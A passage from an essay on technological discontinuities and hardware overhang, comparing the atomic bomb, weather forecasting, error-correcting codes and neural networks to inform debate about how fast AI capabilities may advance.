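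Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work. The answer came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process called fission. Within months, several groups showed that fission also released extra neutrons. According to *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), physicists generally came to see a weapon as plausible in about 1939.

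Making an atomic bomb took enough of the right material as well as knowledge of fission. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that readily sustains a fast chain reaction, and it is hard to separate because it is chemically almost identical to the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. A bomb also needs a critical mass of either material, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece for the reaction to keep going.

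The Manhattan Project, the US program to build the bomb, was therefore mostly an industrial project. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts its cost at about $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90% of the money went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. The Brookings Institution separately estimates the cost at $20 billion. Grace puts the spending, which was spread over several years, at roughly 1% of US economic output in 1943. About half went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, to avoid waiting to see which worked best. The first test took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

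With fission as the last missing input, the waiting time was five years and the invention lag nearly seven. The last input could instead be the nuclear material, which was not available in sufficient quantity until 1945. That choice makes the waiting time 12 years and the invention lag a matter of weeks.

Either way, no stock of unused fissile material had built up. The United States had made only nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests in the Pacific, because it used the material about as fast as the factories could supply it. In this respect the bomb was the opposite of a hardware overhang, and the jump in power did not come from stockpiled material.

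### Why there was no feeble first bomb

Grace attributes the jump mainly to physics. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, while nuclear weapons draw on the much stronger forces inside the nucleus. Completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, some 17 million times the 4.6 megajoules released by a kilogram of TNT.

The first bombs captured only a tiny part of this. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and had the explosive energy of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 4,500 times its own weight in TNT. That was only around one four-thousandth of what complete fission would give, but still far more than the best chemical bomb of the same weight could release.

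But a better physical process can start with only a small improvement. Grace points out that the first jet cars to break the land speed record were only slightly faster than the cars they replaced, although jets could eventually go much faster. Weak early atomic bombs might have made progress in explosives similarly gradual, but Grace thinks that critical mass prevented this, since a device that was much too small would not explode at all.

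A commenter on Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from poor-quality plutonium can blow itself apart before much of it reacts, and the Davy Crockett, a small American weapon of the Cold War, could yield as little as 10 tons of TNT. The objection holds for total energy but less well for energy per unit of weight. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so even at 10 tons it released around 400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Another reason for skipping weak prototypes was probably that a test device would have used up scarce material needed for a working weapon.

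The number of years in the jump also reflects how slowly explosives had improved. Gunpowder releases about half as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the bomb, releases about 1.8 times as much. That is a 3.6-fold improvement over some 1,140 years. Fat Man was about 2,500 times as powerful as hexanitrobenzene, so at the same exponential rate the step was worth

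1,140 × log 2,500 / log 3.6 ≈ 7,000 years

AI Impacts still gets a jump of more than 3,000 years if it assumes steady linear growth or leaves out the early figure for gunpowder. The exact number means little, but the jump appears with any sensible choice of curve.

### Energy per weight or energy per dollar

The jump disappears, however, if one measures cost. In Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, an early bomb costs about $25 million to produce, and the same explosive energy from TNT costs about $21 million. AI Impacts' later comparison is somewhat less favorable to the bomb:

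| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |

These figures are rough. The prices of ordinary explosives date from about 25 years before the bomb and leave out the cost of other weapon parts, such as the casing and fuse. The cost of an extra atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot whether he knew how much his bomb had cost. AI Impacts had too short a price series to measure a trend, so it concludes only that a large jump in cost-effectiveness looks unlikely.

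Christiano's general view is that important technologies begin with versions that are barely worth having, and the cost figures fit this quite well. He argued that a few more years and tens of billions of dollars would have made the bomb a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an extreme one. A 2013 US plan supports the idea of later improvement. It implies a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, around one-fortieth of the 1946 cost, although the estimate is very approximate and some of those weapons may have been refurbished.

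One theory of why progress tends to be smooth is that people build a thing as soon as it becomes slightly worthwhile, so it doesn't start out far more cost-effective than what came before. Grace doubts that this explains the bomb. Nobody had rejected building one earlier as too expensive, because a few years before the project most physicists did not think it possible. Grace suggests instead that the United States paid extra for speed until the bomb was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. Other countries' later projects cost much less. If this is right, the similar cost-effectiveness partly reflects American haste rather than a general tendency toward smooth progress.

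Explosive energy is also an imperfect measure of destruction, and correcting for this can make the atomic bomb look either better or worse value than it does in the cost table. Measuring the area damaged makes it look worse. The distance at which a blast does serious damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. By that rule, 20,000 separate one-ton explosions would damage about 27 times as much ground as one 20,000-ton explosion.

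The atomic bomb looks much better when delivery is included. As Grace notes, an atomic bomb needs one plane where ordinary bombs need many, and planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. On the night of March 9, 1945, 279 American bombers burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo. In August, one bomber destroyed between four and five square miles of Hiroshima, about 80 times the area per bomb-carrying plane. Grace generally expects progress to look smoother on measures that people care about, but concedes that the reverse may be true for nuclear weapons.

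Yudkowsky objects that one can always find some measure on which a technology looks ordinary, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry instead of destruction per bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his argument that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, without having looked gradual at the time. Christiano replied that the smooth examples were not hand-picked and that, apart from nuclear weapons, hardly anyone could name a jump like the one Yudkowsky expected. The survey of technologies supports Christiano's view that such jumps are rare, but it doesn't settle which measure to use for a particular technology.

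The better measure depends on the decision. A government choosing how to spend a fixed military budget in 1946 had good reason to look at cost. For people in a city within range of a bomber, the damage one plane could do mattered more, and it had just risen enormously. Cost would also have been hard to use for forecasting. Even in 2015, Grace found little information about what explosives had cost before the war, and nobody could have inferred from those prices that a single plane would soon be able to destroy the center of a city.

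## Weather forecasting and error-correcting codes

Aeroplanes waited for engines and atomic bombs for a discovery in physics, but some ideas, like AI, have waited mainly for computing power. Physicists knew in outline how to compute the weather decades before any machine could do it fast enough to be useful. In 1960 an engineer described an excellent way to correct errors in digital messages, but hardly anybody used it until the 1990s. Faster computers eventually made both ideas practical, and weather forecasting has now gone through this kind of change twice.

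### Calculating tomorrow's weather

In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather in two steps. The forecaster would first use observations to work out the current state of the atmosphere, then use the laws of physics to calculate how it would change (Lynch, *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*). Bjerknes listed seven quantities to track (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of the wind) and seven equations connecting them. He saw no way to solve the equations numerically and suggested working with charts instead.

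The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson replaced the charts with arithmetic. His method, which modern forecasting models still resemble, covers the atmosphere with a grid and stores the pressure, wind and other quantities at each point. The equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing, so that

new value = old value + rate of change × time step

For example, if more air flows into the column above a point than flows out, the pressure there rises. Repeating the calculation from the new values extends the forecast by another step.

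Richardson worked through one example by hand, for two points in central Europe, and published it in 1922. He calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure, but the barometer had hardly moved. Lynch later programmed a computer to follow Richardson's method on the same data and got 145 again. The recorded winds and pressures were slightly out of balance, which produced huge, fast waves in the calculation that were absent from the real atmosphere. When Lynch filtered the starting data to remove the imbalance, the predicted change fell to less than one hectopascal.

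Even with good data, the method was far too slow. Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate continuously to keep up with the weather.

Speed was not the only thing missing. In 1928 mathematicians showed that such a calculation becomes unstable unless the time step is short enough:

time step < distance between grid points / speed of the fastest wave

With points 200 kilometers apart and waves moving at 300 meters per second, the limit on the time step is about 11 minutes. Richardson had used a much longer step. Forecasters also needed a better theory of large-scale air movements and regular measurements from high in the atmosphere, which came from balloons carrying radio instruments. A computer in 1922 would have sped up Richardson's forecasts, but most would still have been wrong.

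By the late 1940s these other pieces were largely in place. The meteorologist Jule Charney had simplified the equations to leave out the fast waves, which allowed longer time steps. In 1950 his group, which the mathematician John von Neumann had set up at Princeton, used ENIAC to calculate four forecasts. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer and assumed that the spin of each parcel of air, added to the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation, stays constant as the parcel moves. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so ENIAC was only just fast enough. The forecasts matched the real large-scale weather reasonably well.

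### Seventy years of slow improvement

ENIAC's forecasts were for days that had already passed. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, date the first real-time forecasts to 1954, in Stockholm. A US government unit began issuing routine forecasts in May 1955.

These early forecasts were not very good. Models with several layers should have been more realistic, but they did consistently worse than the single-layer model, and forecasters went back to a single layer in 1958. According to *Before 1955*, a University of Michigan history of the field, calculation became more accurate than experienced human forecasters only after well over a decade of routine use. The waiting time from Bjerknes's proposal to ENIAC was 41 years, and the invention lag from ENIAC to routine forecasts was about ten. Neither ended in a jump, because calculation started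 out less accurate than human forecasters and overtook them gradually.

Forecasts have improved steadily since then. Bauer and colleagues report that their useful range grew by about one day per decade over the 40 years to 2015, so that a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years before. Lynch gives a longer American record, beginning in 1955, in which three-day forecasts became as skillful as 36-hour forecasts had been about 15 years earlier, which is the same rate. This record shows the effects of individual upgrades, such as a six-layer model that immediately improved one-day forecasts in 1966, but none stands out much from the trend.

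The computing power behind this steady progress grew exponentially. The supercomputer that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used in 2006 was about ten billion times faster than ENIAC. Each extra day of useful forecast therefore came with roughly 60 to 100 times more computing, as well as satellites and better methods.

One reason is that a finer grid requires much more computation. Halving the distance between points in both horizontal directions gives four times as many points, and the stability limit then requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows eightfold. If the vertical spacing is also halved, the work grows sixteenfold. The other reason is chaos. Small errors in the starting data grow until they swamp the forecast, so better starting data and a finer grid can extend the useful forecast by only a limited time.

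The clearest exception to the smooth trend came from data that forecasters already had but could not fully use. Satellites had been producing vast numbers of observations since the 1980s. Fitting a model to all the observations from a period of time together required a technique that took more than ten years to develop. ECMWF introduced it in 1997. Within a few years, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has few weather stations, were almost as accurate as those for the Northern Hemisphere.

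### Forecasts learned from past weather

In the early 2020s, researchers found a second way to forecast the weather with computers. They train a neural network on past weather instead of programming the physical equations. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict the state a few hours later. Forecasters make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

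This requires a long, complete and consistent record of the weather. Most developers use ERA5, which ECMWF made by combining its physical model with old observations to get the best estimate of the atmosphere at each moment. Pinnington (2026), in *Introduction to Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP)*, describes it as more than 50 years of blended observations and physics. So the second method depended on the success of the first. The second method also partly revives an approach that Richardson rejected. British forecasters in his day searched an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the current map, but he doubted that the atmosphere would repeat itself closely enough for this to work.

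Experts disagreed about how far machine learning would go. *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of ECMWF teaching slides from 2020, listed possible outcomes for the field in ten years, ranging from no long-term effect to discarding the conventional models. The slides described a simple test on a global grid of only 60 by 31 points. *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, a 2021 review, called it "not inconceivable" that the physical models would one day become obsolete, but said this would take several fundamental breakthroughs.

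In January 2021 ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning. In *The next 10 years of machine learning at ECMWF*, Dueben, who coordinated this work, named more data, new computing hardware and new software as the reasons to pursue machine learning then, and said the field was only beginning. In October 2021, in *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*, Durran presented a network that forecast six quantities on a grid of about 1.4 degrees, or roughly 150 kilometers.

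Breakthroughs came almost at once. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) lists learned models from 2022 onward that rivaled or beat the physical ones. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the best physical system on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The Chinese company Huawei got similar results with a different design. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, became fully operational in February 2025, four years into the ten-year plan. In July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time to show how uncertain the outlook is.

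### How large the step was

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS makes errors 5% to 15% smaller than the Centre's physical model, the IFS, on most measures up to 15 days ahead. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, gives figures for the IFS's earlier progress too, which makes it possible to convert part of this advantage into years:

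| Forecast five days ahead | Earlier fall in IFS errors | Further reduction with AIFS | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up | 40% in about 40 years | 10% | 8 |
| Temperature 2 m above the ground | 25% in 30 years | 10–15% | 11–17 |

The last column assumes that errors used to fall by a constant percentage each year. For rain and snow, ECMWF puts the gain at up to one day of extra lead time, or about ten years of progress at the usual rate of one day per decade. Machine learning therefore brought a step of around ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Several learned models released between 2022 and 2025 contributed to this gain, so each one's step over the previous best was probably smaller.

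Some of the advantage could come from smoothing. A model that blurs sharp details makes smaller errors on average but does worse on extremes. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS but tends to underestimate their intensity, and Haiden finds that its successive forecasts are about as steady as the average of many IFS runs. But smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because the version of AIFS that makes many forecasts also beats its physical counterpart by up to 10% to 15% on a score that accounts for the whole range of predicted outcomes.

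The efficiency of running forecasts jumped far more than their accuracy did. By contrast, the first atomic bombs brought a jump in power but not in cost-effectiveness. The hardware-overhang argument would also lead us to expect forecasts that take under a minute. However, AIFS still depends on computation by ECMWF's physical system, which supplies both its training archive and the starting conditions of each forecast.

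The physical model is also still improving. Its skill rose more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, and it runs on a 9-kilometer grid, compared with 31 kilometers for AIFS. ECMWF upgraded both systems on May 12, 2026. Its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new AIFS lost some accuracy, especially for temperatures near the ground, in exchange for more kinds of output and better physical consistency. Pinnington describes the next attempt, forecasting directly from observations. If that works as well, it would remove much of the remaining dependence on physical models.

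### The Shannon limit

Radio links and telephone lines add noise, which turns some of the ones in a digital message into zeros and the reverse. Engineers protect messages by adding extra bits that allow the receiver to find and correct the errors. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that this can make errors as rare as one likes, provided that the data rate stays below

*W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second

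where *W* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

The formula also gives the weakest signal that can carry data at a given rate. Engineers measure how far a code falls short of this Shannon limit in decibels, where each 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power and 3 decibels is about a factor of two. Shannon proved that codes close to the limit exist, but his proof didn't provide one that anybody could decode in practice. A block carrying 252 bits of information has about 10⁷⁶ possible messages, far too many to compare with the received block one by one.

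### Gallager's codes

Robert Gallager found a practical way around this in his doctoral thesis, completed at MIT in 1960. The expanded version, *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager 1963), builds a code from many small checks, each requiring that a few particular bits contain an even number of ones. In one example with 20 bits, each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers four bits. The codes are called "low-density" because each check involves few bits.

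The decoder starts with the probability that each bit is a one, based on the strength of the received signal, and uses the checks to improve these probabilities. Suppose that three bits must contain an even number of ones, and that the first has a 10% chance of being a one and the second an 80% chance. The third is a one if exactly one of the others is, which has a probability of

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

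If the signal alone gave the third bit a 40% chance, combining the two pieces of evidence raises this to about 65%. The decoder does the same for every bit and every check, then repeats this with the new probabilities until nearly all of them are close to zero or one. The work per bit in each round does not depend on the length of the message, so long codes become practical.

The method works badly when evidence loops back and gets counted again. In an MIT News article on Gallager's work, coding researcher David Forney compared this to a rumor that seems more credible because the same people keep repeating it. Long blocks with few bits per check make these loops longer and less harmful.

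Gallager tested his codes on an IBM 7090, one of the most powerful computers of the time. In one test, they needed 4.4 decibels less power than sending the data without a code. But one round of decoding took about a tenth of a second for a block of around 500 bits, so if a block needed ten rounds, the computer could decode only about 250 bits of information per second. Gallager didn't have enough computer time to measure error rates much below one in 10,000, though practical systems needed lower ones. He later told MIT News that he had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were, but also suspected they might not be good.

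The shortage of computing therefore made the codes impractical to use and hid the evidence that they were worth waiting for.

### Turbo codes and the rediscovery

Most coding researchers worked on other approaches for the next 30 years. By the 1970s, NASA had a standard that combined two older kinds of code and came within about 2.5 decibels of the Shannon limit. At a conference in Geneva in 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes. The sender encodes the message twice with simple codes, the second time after scrambling the order of the bits. Two decoders then take turns, each passing on only the new information it has produced, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice.

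Berrou's field was chip design, and the codes came largely from trial and error. Costello and Forney (2006) recall in *Channel Coding* that many experts assumed the results contained a 3-decibel mistake. Other laboratories confirmed the results within a year.

| Method | Distance from the Shannon limit | Power compared with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coding | 7.8 decibels | 6 times |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 decibels | 78% more |
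| First turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 decibels | 17% more |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001 | 0.04 decibels | 1% more |

The success of turbo codes led researchers to other methods that decode in repeated rounds. Daniel Spielman at MIT and David MacKay at Cambridge separately rediscovered codes like Gallager's. In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, MacKay and Neal (1996) found that these codes performed almost as well as turbo codes. The 0.04-decibel result came from a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, measured against a slightly stricter limit for two-valued signals. The main change from Gallager's design was to include some bits in more checks than others.

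By 2006, turbo codes were in the standards for third-generation mobile phones and deep-space communication, and Gallager's low-density parity-check codes were in those for satellite television and high-speed Ethernet. National Academies Press describes Gallager's codes as the most widely used error-correcting codes today.

### Hardware or neglect

MIT News attributes the long delay to 1960s technology, which could not handle the decoding. Costello and Forney accept this explanation for the 1960s and 1970s, but say it is "not so easy to explain" why researchers kept ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s.

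A rough comparison of speeds supports them. In 1969 the company Linkabit built a decoder for a rival kind of code that ran at 2 million bits per second, about 8,000 times as fast as Gallager's mainframe, assuming ten rounds. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a general-purpose machine would have matched Linkabit's speed around 1989. But Linkabit's machine was built for one job, and special-purpose chips for Gallager's codes could have come much earlier. In 1981 Michael Tanner published a paper that generalized the codes and noted how well their decoding suited large integrated circuits, but it too was largely forgotten.

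Spacecraft could perhaps have used the codes sooner. The 1968 Pioneer mission sent only 512 bits per second, and a fraction of a decibel is very valuable in deep space. But the short blocks Gallager could test were not clearly better than the alternatives, and the best later results needed blocks of thousands of bits or more.

Turbo codes are even stronger evidence that a lack of ideas was the obstacle in the later years. Their decoding was about as complex as that of the NASA standard they outperformed, and their main decoding algorithm had been in print since 1974. Somebody could probably have built a turbo code by the early 1980s.

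If the necessary chips became available around 1980, Gallager's codes had a waiting time of about 20 years due to hardware, then an invention lag of about 15 due to neglect. Much of the field was working on algebraic codes. Researchers judged these by the smallest number of differences between two valid messages, which turned out to be the wrong thing to maximize. People from outside the specialty helped revive Gallager's idea, as they do with many neglected papers that suddenly attract citations.

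### Why the steps differed

Computing power that doubles every two years grows about 180-fold during a 15-year lag. Coding in 1993 therefore had a hardware overhang, and a later survey, *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015), calls turbo codes a "quantum leap". But the size of the jump in years depends on how progress is measured. Suppose that coding's gap to the theoretical limit had narrowed from 7.8 decibels in 1948 to 2.5 in 1977. If progress is measured as a fixed number of decibels per year, the turbo code's further reduction of 1.8 decibels was worth ten years of progress. Since 16 years had passed, there was no discontinuity. If each year instead removed a constant percentage of the remaining gap, the turbo code was worth 32 years of progress, which leaves a discontinuity of 16 years.

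In the late 1980s, two researchers independently found that repeated decoding could improve the NASA standard by about a decibel. NASA used this method to rescue the Galileo mission to Jupiter after the main antenna failed to open. The method was more complex than the original standard, but it shows that some researchers were already working with the main idea behind turbo codes.

The three cases differ most in what was ready when the method first worked. In the 1950s, computers were barely fast enough for the simplest weather model, so every later improvement had to wait for faster machines, better data or better theory. In error-correcting codes and machine-learned weather forecasting, the hardware was already well beyond what the methods needed, and researchers could make most of the gain within a few years. This supports the basic claim behind hardware overhang, that progress can be faster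 when the idea arrives last than when the hardware does.

These cases give less support to the idea that surplus hardware makes the jump very large. In 1993, better codes could have saved at most another 2.5 decibels, less than half of the transmitter's power, however much computing an engineer had. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for reliably predicting dangerous weather at about one to two weeks. Nobody has shown that general AI has a comparable limit close to its present performance, so surplus computing could probably take it further than these cases suggest.

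## Neural networks before and after fast processors

Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind today's AI by the late 1990s, but for years these ideas were useful only on small problems. Between about 2010 and 2016, neural networks overtook older methods for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. People still disagree about what had held neural networks back, and whether a better method might be held back now.

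### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and sends the output to the next layer. In an image recognizer, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a score for each possible label.

Backpropagation is a method for working out how to change the weights. After the network labels an image, the program measures the error. It then works backward from the last layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

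new weight = old weight − learning rate × change in error per unit of weight

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The program repeats this process over the whole set of training images, often dozens or hundreds of times. One backward pass calculates which direction to adjust every weight, so even a network with millions of weights can learn this way.

The method has trouble with deep networks, which have many layers, because the correction shrinks or grows as it passes back through each layer. If every layer cuts it to a quarter, eight layers shrink it about 65,000-fold, and the first layers barely learn. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

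### Old ideas and missing inputs

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and notes that others reinvented it twice. It became widely known in the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. LeCun's network had about 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 images in three days on a workstation. It misread 5% of new digits. Banks later used its successors to read checks.

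In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences such as speech or text. Recurrent networks read one item at a time and feed their previous state back in, so during training a correction has to travel back through every step. The LSTM adds a memory cell that can hold a value unchanged over many steps, which keeps the correction from vanishing.

Small neural networks already did useful work in the 1990s, so the idea that remained latent was that much larger networks, trained in the same way, could handle ordinary photographs and conversation. Researchers still lacked the affordable computing power, large sets of labeled examples and some of the training techniques that these networks needed.

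Hooker blames the delay largely on hardware. Ordinary processors handle instructions more or less in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a parallel machine can do many of these calculations at once. Researchers called for such machines in the early 1980s, and several groups built special hardware for neural networks. But these machines had no consumer market to pay for their development, and most did not last long.

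Hooker goes too far, however, in saying that training networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". LeCun's network had several layers. Enough raw speed for much larger networks also existed by 1997, when the fastest supercomputer, ASCI Red, could do about a trillion calculations a second, roughly a third of the peak speed of the two gaming cards that trained the famous network AlexNet in 2012. But researchers lacked computing cheap enough to risk on an unfashionable method. ASCI Red cost tens of millions of dollars, while the two cards cost about a thousand.

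Labeled data came later. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, had 60,000 training images. ImageNet, released in 2009, has over 14 million photographs. ImageNet's makers used crowdsourcing to sort them into more than 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Some of the missing techniques were very simple. One was a unit that outputs zero when its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, which weakens the correction less than the older curves do. Another was switching off random units during training so that the network relies less on memorizing examples. People could have thought of these without new materials or machines, but cheap computing made it much easier to find out which worked.

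### Training on graphics cards

Graphics cards for video games do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Researchers trained small networks on them in 2005 but got only modest gains in speed, and they had to write each calculation as a graphics operation. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. By 2009 another group was running convolutional networks about a hundred times faster on a card than on an ordinary processor.

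Many researchers had concluded that depth didn't help neural networks and had turned to more complicated methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain deep networks just needed more training. They used standard backpropagation to train networks with two to nine hidden layers, and slightly distorted the MNIST digits before each pass so that the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

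Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on a single graphics card. The card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, on which the same training would have taken about six months. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. As with Gallager's codes, researchers had lacked the computing power to show that an old idea was good.

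The new record was only a small improvement. It would be a jump of about eight years by AI Impacts' formula, because the record had previously taken three years to fall from 40 mistakes to 39, but that is far too little data to establish a trend.

The 40-fold gain in speed is more impressive. It equals almost 11 years of hardware progress if processors double in speed every two years, and it came from graphics cards that gamers were already buying. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed gain of more than 50-fold and still better digit results from combining several networks. In a 2011 contest to recognize German traffic signs, networks from the same group made about half as many mistakes as the average person.

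### AlexNet

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to label photographs from ImageNet. They trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the judges counted an error if none was right.

| Year | Winner | Images mislabeled | Reduction from the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Older method | 28.2% | |
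| 2011 | Older method | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network like LeCun's, but with eight layers and 60 million weights, and it trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that a version trained with extra images lowered the error rate to 15.3%. The best entry from any other team in 2012 had an error rate of about 26%.

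The rest of the field switched quickly. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later recalled that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 competition.

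### Was AlexNet a jump?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and then by 9.4 points with AlexNet, which is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only one of those years had passed, so the jump was about three years. The jump is four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by 1 divided by the error rate.

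The earlier trend, though, consists of only two winning scores from one contest, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had mislabeled 27.3% of the images instead of 25.8%, all three calculations would give more than ten years. The older methods also stopped improving in 2012. Spreading their earlier gain over two years instead of one puts AlexNet 8 to 13 years ahead of them, depending on the measure. We can't tell from the contest whether the jump was small or substantial.

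It also does not show what a deep network would have scored in 2010. A smaller one might have done only slightly better than the older methods, which would have made AlexNet's result look less sudden. A longer record from an earlier contest, Pascal VOC, which began in 2005, could help establish the trend.

The error rate fell proportionally more in 2014 and in 2015 than it did with AlexNet, and it fell by about a third a year on average from 2012 to 2017. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of much faster progress than an isolated leap. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AlexNet was the first entry to beat a human beginner. A trained person mislabeled 5.1% of images, and no winning entry did better until ResNet in 2015.

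Surplus hardware probably helped to keep this progress fast. If the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2017, it grew almost 1,200-fold in total. Better chips on a fixed budget would explain about a sixfold increase. The remaining factor of about 200 came from using more machines, more expensive ones, or the same ones for longer. This surplus was a hardware overhang in AI Impacts' sense, but people took years to use it because they first had to find the money and learn to train larger networks.

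### Speech and translation

Deep networks improved speech recognition before image recognition. In 2011 Microsoft researchers tested one on recordings of phone calls and cut the share of wrong words by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The network learned from 309 hours of speech, while the older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. A year later, AlexNet cut errors in image recognition by a similar proportion.

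Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots results in several fields. In object detection (finding and labeling the things in a picture), results barely improved for years and then began to rise in 2012 or 2013.

Translation took longer. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one LSTM to read an English sentence and another to write it in French. Their system scored 34.8 on a standard 100-point scale, compared with 33.3 for a typical system of the older kind and 37.0 for the best of that kind. Two years later Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks and reported about 60% fewer errors in tests with human judges.

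The last thing an old idea needs to work can therefore arrive at different times for different uses. Reading digits took little computing or data, recognizing photographs took more, and translation also required a way to handle whole sentences. Some of these fields changed quite abruptly, but the changes were spread over more than two decades, starting with LeCun's digit reader.

### Moravec's explanation

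Long before AlexNet, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed an explanation for AI's slow start. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. Computers had improved enormously since the 1960s, but AI researchers had used cheaper and cheaper ones. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* describes how $10 million supercomputers gave way to $1 million machines in the 1970s, and eventually to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars.

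As a result, the typical AI machine ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for decades. It reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997. By then, machines could read text and recognize speech, and robot vehicles could drive across the country.

Moravec also estimated how much computing a brain does. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions per point:

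10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

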